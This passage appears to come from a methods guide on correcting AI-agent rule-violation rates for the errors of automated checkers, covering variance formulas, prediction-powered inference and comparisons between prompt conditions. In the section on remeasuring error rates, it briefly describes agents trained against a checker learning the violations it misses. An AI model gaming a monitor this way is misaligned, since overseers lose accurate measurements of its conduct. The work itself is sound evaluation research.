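The flag rate, the sensitivity and the specificity are all estimates, and a confidence interval should reflect all three. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance. With *f* for the flag rate among *n* runs, *m*0 for the number of compliant runs in the gold set and *m*1 for the number of violations in it:

variance of *p* = [*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*0 + *p*² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*1] / *J*²

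If the 6.7% comes from 1,000 runs and the checker's error rates come from a separate gold set of 200 compliant runs and 50 violations, the standard error of the corrected rate is 2.0 percentage points. The 95% interval is −1.9% to 5.9%, or 0% to 5.9% after removing the impossible negative values. Treating the error rates as exact would narrow the interval to 0.2% to 3.8%, which would wrongly appear to rule out an agent that never broke the rule.

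Nearly four fifths of this variance comes from the specificity, and less than 1% from the sensitivity. Labelling 2,000 compliant runs instead of 200 would reduce the margin from 3.9 points to 2.1, while labelling more violations would hardly change it. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the labels gives about 10 compliant runs for each violation here, but it assumes that the flag rate is close to the true rate. Minimising the variance directly, with a true rate of 2%, gives about 36 compliant runs for each violation. A gold set designed to measure recall, with as many violations as possible, is therefore poorly suited to correcting a low violation rate.

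The division by *J*² makes weak checkers hard to correct. In Firouzi and Ghafari's study, CodeQL and Semgrep both had a *J* of about 0.23, which turns an error of one percentage point in the flag rate into an error of more than four points in the corrected rate.

Several methods are used to calculate the interval. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that Rogan and Gladen's interval performs poorly because it uses a normal approximation, and that three common alternatives treat sensitivity and specificity as known. Lee and colleagues recommend adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each error rate's counts, and about two of each to the flag counts, before applying the variance formula. After a small further shift of the interval's centre, this method gives a range of zero to 5.7% in the example. In their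 simulations, such intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw rate almost never did.

When several runs share a task, the cluster bootstrap can include all three sources of uncertainty. In the study of AI reviewers, each of 10,000 rounds resampled whole papers, drew a new sensitivity and specificity from the range the labelled sample allowed, and applied the formula to the result. If the gold set contains no false alarms, every draw gives a specificity of 100%, so the simulation also needs the imaginary counts or a Bayesian prior.

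### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is a newer correction that uses human labels on a random sample of the runs to measure how much the checker overcounts violations. Researchers subtract this amount from the flag rate on the other runs, without estimating sensitivity or specificity. If the checker flags 17 of 250 labelled runs and people find violations in 5, it overcounts by 12 runs, or 4.8 percentage points. If it flags 6.7% of the other runs, the corrected rate is 1.9%.

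A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much influence the checker has:

corrected rate = violation rate in the labelled runs + λ × (flag rate in the other runs − flag rate in the labelled runs)

Setting λ to 1 gives the basic method, and setting it to 0 ignores the checker. Researchers choose the value that minimizes the variance.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods with the Rogan-Gladen formula. It proves that the basic method has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples and that no method can improve on PPI++ for yes-or-no verdicts without further assumptions. The table applies the paper's formulas to the dependency checker, with 250 randomly chosen labelled runs and 1,000 unlabelled ones. The margins for the 2% rate are rough because only about five of the labelled runs would be violations.

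| Method | 95% margin at a true rate of 2% | 95% margin at a true rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | ±3.7 points | ±4.6 points |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | ±3.1 points | ±4.0 points |
| Labelled runs only, no checker | ±1.7 points | ±5.0 points |
| PPI++ | ±1.6 points | ±3.4 points |

At a true rate of 2%, both Rogan-Gladen and the basic method are less precise than using the human labels alone, because the checker's false alarms add more noise than its verdicts remove. Even with unlimited unlabelled runs, the Rogan-Gladen correction would beat the labels alone only if the true rate were above about 8%. Lee and colleagues tested seven language models as judges of pairs of chatbot answers and found that none was accurate enough to beat the human labels alone. When a violation is rare, it may therefore be best to read a random sample of runs and report the violation rate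 in that sample. Mohl and colleagues suggest planning for about 200 transcripts, which gives a margin of error of less than 5 percentage points when the true rate is 10% or lower.

Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference is biased if violations are more common in the labelled set than in the runs under study, while Rogan-Gladen remains correct as long as the checker's error rates are the same in both. In the gold set of 200 compliant runs and 50 violations, the checker flags 55 runs, so it overcounts by only 2 percentage points. Prediction-powered inference would subtract those 2 points from the measured rate of 6.7% and give 4.7%, more than twice the true rate. Rogan-Gladen is therefore the right choice for a gold set deliberately rich in violations, and PPI++ for a random sample of the runs under study.

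Researchers who labelled flagged and unflagged runs at different rates already have a corrected rate from their weighted labels. In the earlier example of 2,000 runs, those labels gave an estimated 120 violations, or 6%, without either formula. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work applying prediction-powered inference to AI evaluation assumes a fixed sampling plan. Recent extensions let researchers use earlier results to choose which cases to label next.

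### Comparing two conditions

Many studies care less about a single rate than about a difference, such as whether a rules file reduces violations. If the checker has the same error rates in both arms, the false alarms cancel, and the difference in flag rates equals *J* times the true difference. With a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95, *J* is 0.65:

| | Flag rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
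| Without the rules file | 12% | (0.12 − 0.05) / 0.65 = 10.8% |
| With the rules file | 8% | (0.08 − 0.05) / 0.65 = 4.6% |
| Difference | 4 points | 6.2 points |

Checker error made the measured effect smaller but did not change its direction. It distorted the relative effect even more, because the file appeared to prevent a third of violations when it prevented more than half.

Unequal error rates can create a difference where none exists. Suppose agents break the rule in 10% of runs in both arms, and the specificity is 0.95 in both. Without the file, the checker's sensitivity is 0.90. With it, agents avoid the obvious violations but commit subtler ones as often, and the sensitivity falls to 0.60:

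flag rate without the file = 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 13.5%

flag rate with the file = 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 10.5%

The file appears to prevent more than a fifth of violations even though it prevents none. At lower violation rates, a change in specificity distorts the flag rate more. If 2% of runs are in violation, the same fall in sensitivity would lower the flag rate from 6.7% to 6.1%, while a fall in specificity from 0.95 to 0.93 would raise it from 6.7% to 8.7%.

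Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the general rule for comparing two arms. Each arm has a net error, which is its false alarms minus its misses as a share of all its cases, and the measured difference between the arms is wrong by the difference between their net errors. The net errors can differ even when the scorer's overall score is high. Crayton asked six language models about cities, films and scientists that do not exist, then varied the follow-up prompt. An automatic scorer decided whether each answer made an unsupported claim. In an audit of 288 answers, the scorer's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.916, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six prompts. The audit was too small to establish that the true rates differed.

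A second audit compared the same models' answers to the same questions under four prompts, with 300 answers per prompt. The scorer found a rate of unsupported claims 9.3 percentage points higher under a prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge than under a neutral one. A more careful rater found a difference of 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. That rater was a language model, so the audit shows that two automated methods disagreed but not which was more accurate.

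Estimating error rates separately for each arm removes the bias but needs many labels. Crayton tried this on another pair of prompts with 48 labelled answers per arm. The corrected difference was 3.2 points, but the interval ran from −14.6 to 19.7. He estimates that distinguishing a false-alarm rate of 20% from one of 30% takes 292 compliant cases in each arm. Labelling the same tasks in both arms and comparing those labels directly is often a better use of the labelling effort.

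Using one arm's error rates to correct the other can be worse than no correction. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two language models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but two automated judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with shared error rates, the apparent deficits grew to 33.0 and 21.8 points, with intervals that excluded zero. The judges were much worse at grading Gemma 3's answers, and dividing by a small *J* magnified the error this caused. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but with one judge the interval ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but overstated the gap at 13 to 15 points.

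Fiedler suggests comparing *J* between the arms before sharing error rates, but warns that similar values are not enough to justify sharing. In his mathematics comparison, the intervals for the change in *J* included zero, yet the shared correction still showed a clear difference between two models that were almost equally accurate. Two arms can also have the same *J* but different error rates. A sensitivity of 0.90 with a specificity of 0.80 gives a *J* of 0.70, as does a sensitivity of 0.80 with a specificity of 0.90, but at a true violation rate of 10% the flag rates are 27% and 17%, respectively. Researchers should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

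### When error rates need measuring again

A checker's error rates still apply if the only change is how often agents break a rule. The rates change when violations, compliant work or the evidence look different from before.

| What has changed | Why the error rates may shift | What to measure again |
|---|---|---|
| Model or agent program | It may break rules in other ways or write another log format | Both rates, on a random sample of the new runs |
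| Programming language or repository | The checker meets unfamiliar syntax, file formats and harmless patterns | Both rates; specificity is usually quicker |
| Prompt or rules file | Agents may replace obvious violations with subtle ones | Both rates in each arm, on the same tasks |
| Training that rewards an absence of flags | Agents may learn the violations that the checker misses | Sensitivity, on newly labelled unflagged runs |
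| The checker itself | Its code gives different verdicts | Both rates, by running it on the existing labelled runs |
| Only how often the rule is broken | Error rates stay the same | Nothing for Rogan-Gladen; new labels for prediction-powered inference |

Training against the checker is especially risky because the flag rate can fall while the corrected rate becomes wrong. Suppose a checker with no false alarms catches 90 of the 100 violations in 1,000 runs. After training, the agent breaks the rule in 60 of 1,000 runs, but the checker catches only 10. Using the old sensitivity of 0.90 gives a corrected rate of 1.1%, although the true rate is 6%. Retesting the checker on the old planted violations would not reveal the change, since it still catches those as well as before, so people need to read some of the new unflagged runs.

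When results are pooled, the error rates used to correct them need the same weighting. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which estimates how much online content breaks a platform's policies, weights each item by how many people see it. If widely seen items are also harder to label, error rates from an unweighted sample give the wrong correction. Similarly, an average specificity across checkers does not suit a benchmark in which some rules apply in almost every run and others almost never. Correcting each common rule separately and then combining the results avoids this problem.

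### Recalculating with the exact checkers

Some checks on a conclusion need no new labels. For example, Dang and colleagues recalculated compliance rates using only SWE-CC's 294 exact checkers. The rates moved by at most 4.7 percentage points, but some models changed rank. Giving agents a file of rules, instead of leaving them to find the rules themselves, still increased compliance for every model in both agent frameworks, and the average gain rose from 8.7 points with all checkers to 12.7 with the exact ones.

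When agents had the file, the order of the models also depended on which checkers were counted. In the simpler framework, DeepSeek V4 Flash led GPT-5.6 Luna by 67.7% to 67.6% with all checkers counted. With only the exact checkers counted, GPT-5.6 Luna led by 69.9% to 66.1%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash also moved ahead of DeepSeek. The benchmark therefore gives good evidence that supplying the rules helps, but weak evidence about which of these models follows them best.

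The different mix of rules may explain some of this. Only 24% of SymPy's checkers are approximate, compared with 85% of those for the astronomy library Astropy. SymPy has 17% of all the checkers but about 37% of the exact ones. A model that does well on SymPy's rules could therefore rank higher when only exact checkers are counted, even if every approximate checker were perfect. Exact checkers can also have bugs, so similar results from both sets do not prove that either is accurate.

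Researchers can also repeat the correction over a range of plausible error rates and report where the conclusion changes. In the example with flag rates of 13.5% and 10.5%, a drop in sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.60 would explain the whole difference. Readers could then judge whether the rules file could have caused that drop.

### What to report

Fiedler's checklist for automated judges asks researchers to state whether a result is corrected, how they chose the labelled cases and what their intervals cover, and to weaken their claims when the judge is poor. For a constraint checker, a report should state at least the following:

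1. The exact constraint, what counts as one case, and the version of the checker.
2. The numbers of flags, passes, abstentions and inapplicable cases, separately for each arm.
3. How people chose and labelled the gold set, including the sampling rates for flagged and unflagged runs, the labellers' agreement, and the agents, languages and repositories it covers.
4. The two-by-two counts behind sensitivity and specificity, with intervals, and with planted violations kept apart from real ones.
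5. The raw and corrected violation rates, the method of correction, any negative value before its replacement with zero, and an interval that includes the uncertainty in the error rates.
6. For a comparison, the error rates in each arm, or the reason for assuming that they are equal and the size of the gap that would overturn the result.
7. Any change to the agents, prompts, training, repositories or checker since people labelled the gold set.
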